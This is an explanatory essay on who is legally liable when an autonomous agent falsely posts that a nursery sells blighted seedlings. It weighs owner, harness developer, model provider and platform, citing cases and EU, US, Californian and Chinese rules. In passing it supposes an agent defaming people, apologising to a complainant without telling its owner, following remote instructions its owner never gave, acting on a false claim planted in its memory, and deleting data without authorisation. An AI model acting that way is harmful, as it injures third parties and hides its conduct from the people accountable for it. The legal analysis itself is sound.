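Suppose the gardening agent falsely posts that a named nursery knowingly sells blighted seedlings, and the nursery loses customers. The post stays up for a week because the agent's owner doesn't check on the agent in that time.

| Party | Why it might be responsible | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Started the agent and left it unchecked | Did not write, read or expect the post |
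| Harness developer | Supplied software that can post without review | Did not choose the task, the forum or the model |
| Model provider | Its model produced the false statement | Warned that the model makes mistakes, and did not publish the text |
| Platform | Displayed the post to readers | Somebody else supplied it |

The owner is the most obvious person to sue. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats the owner's liability as settled because agents are tools and their actions are attributed to their owners. The paper is right that agents aren't legal persons, but attributing the post to the owner isn't enough to make the owner liable. In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, so the nursery would have to persuade a court that the owner was careless to go a week without checking. A public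 figure would have to prove that the owner knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is much harder when the owner never saw the statement.

The closest decision against a user of AI is probably *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a bereavement fare, and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that was a small claim against a company over its own website. A business that configures an agent is in much the same position as the airline, and ComplexDiscovery's *Moltbook and the Rise of AI Agent Networks* warns that the law in many places can treat such an agent as the company's authorised representative or tool. The position of a hobbyist whose agent posts on someone else's forum is less similar to the airline's.

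A complaint would change the owner's position, but perhaps only if the owner received it. If the nursery writes to the agent and the agent apologises without telling anyone, it is unclear whether the owner has had notice. The law often treats what a human employee learns on the job as known to the employer, but no court seems to have decided whether this applies to a personal agent.

The harness developer is further from the harm. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability, though that too binds only people who accept it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not damage to reputation. The directive might help someone whose private files a commercial agent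 deleted, but it would not help the nursery.

The model provider has one favourable decision, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled for the company after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors, didn't believe the claim and never published it. The nursery's case is stronger on each of these points, because forum readers see no warning, some of them believed the post, and the agent published it. The provider could still reply that it could not have known where the text would go.

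In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from liability as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly, so the nursery's quickest remedy there would be to notify the forum. Moltbook's position is slightly weaker than an ordinary forum's because it sends agents instructions. A court might ask whether Moltbook helped create a post, but a general instruction to join discussions probably wouldn't count as helping to create a specific false accusation.

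Anyone may have trouble getting evidence of what an agent did. An owner who returns after a week may find that OpenClaw is about to delete its record of the run.

### Should owners answer for everything their agents do?

The argument for holding owners fully responsible is that they chose to start the agent, benefit from it and can switch it off. The injured person has usually never heard of the harness or the model provider and needs somebody to claim against. Owners who know they will have to pay also have a reason to use draft queues and posting limits. Many legal systems already make some animal owners pay for injuries even if they took reasonable care.

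The main objection to holding owners responsible is that they can't foresee what an agent will do and don't fully control it. Agents also execute "instructions you did not give them", according to Tech Policy Press' *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*. Moltbook can change what thousands of agents do by editing its remote checklist, yet its terms make each owner solely responsible for the result. A false claim saved in an agent's memory a month earlier can also change what it does, even if nobody edits the checklist.

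This objection is partly weak, because anyone who lets a language model post in public can foresee that it will sometimes write something false, even if they may not foresee the particular sentence. An owner can also pin the instruction file or read drafts. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the law does not make owners liable for everything.

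The point about remote instructions is stronger. If the owner is held responsible for every mistake, the platform that issued a bad instruction and the developer that chose an unsafe default have less reason to fix them, although each could make its fix for every agent at once. Most owners also can't judge a remote instruction file.

A reasonable compromise is for the owner to compensate the injured person, with a right to recover the money from any company whose instructions or defects caused the harm. This gives the nursery one person to claim against and still holds those companies responsible. But terms like Moltbook's are designed to prevent that recovery, so legislators or courts would have to limit them. The nursery would also need to know who the owner is, which it may not be able to find out. MJ Rathbun's owner came forward voluntarily and remained anonymous.

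### Limiting where agents may run

In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. They cited the risk of leaks and unauthorised deletion of data, and its energy use. Such a restriction applies before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to prove who wrote a post or what an agent's owner could have foreseen. An employer can also check its own computers far more easily than a forum can identify its users.

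But the restriction protects the institution rather than the public, since a bank clerk's agent could still defame a nursery from a laptop at home. Local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, so the restriction wasn't a general rejection of the technology.
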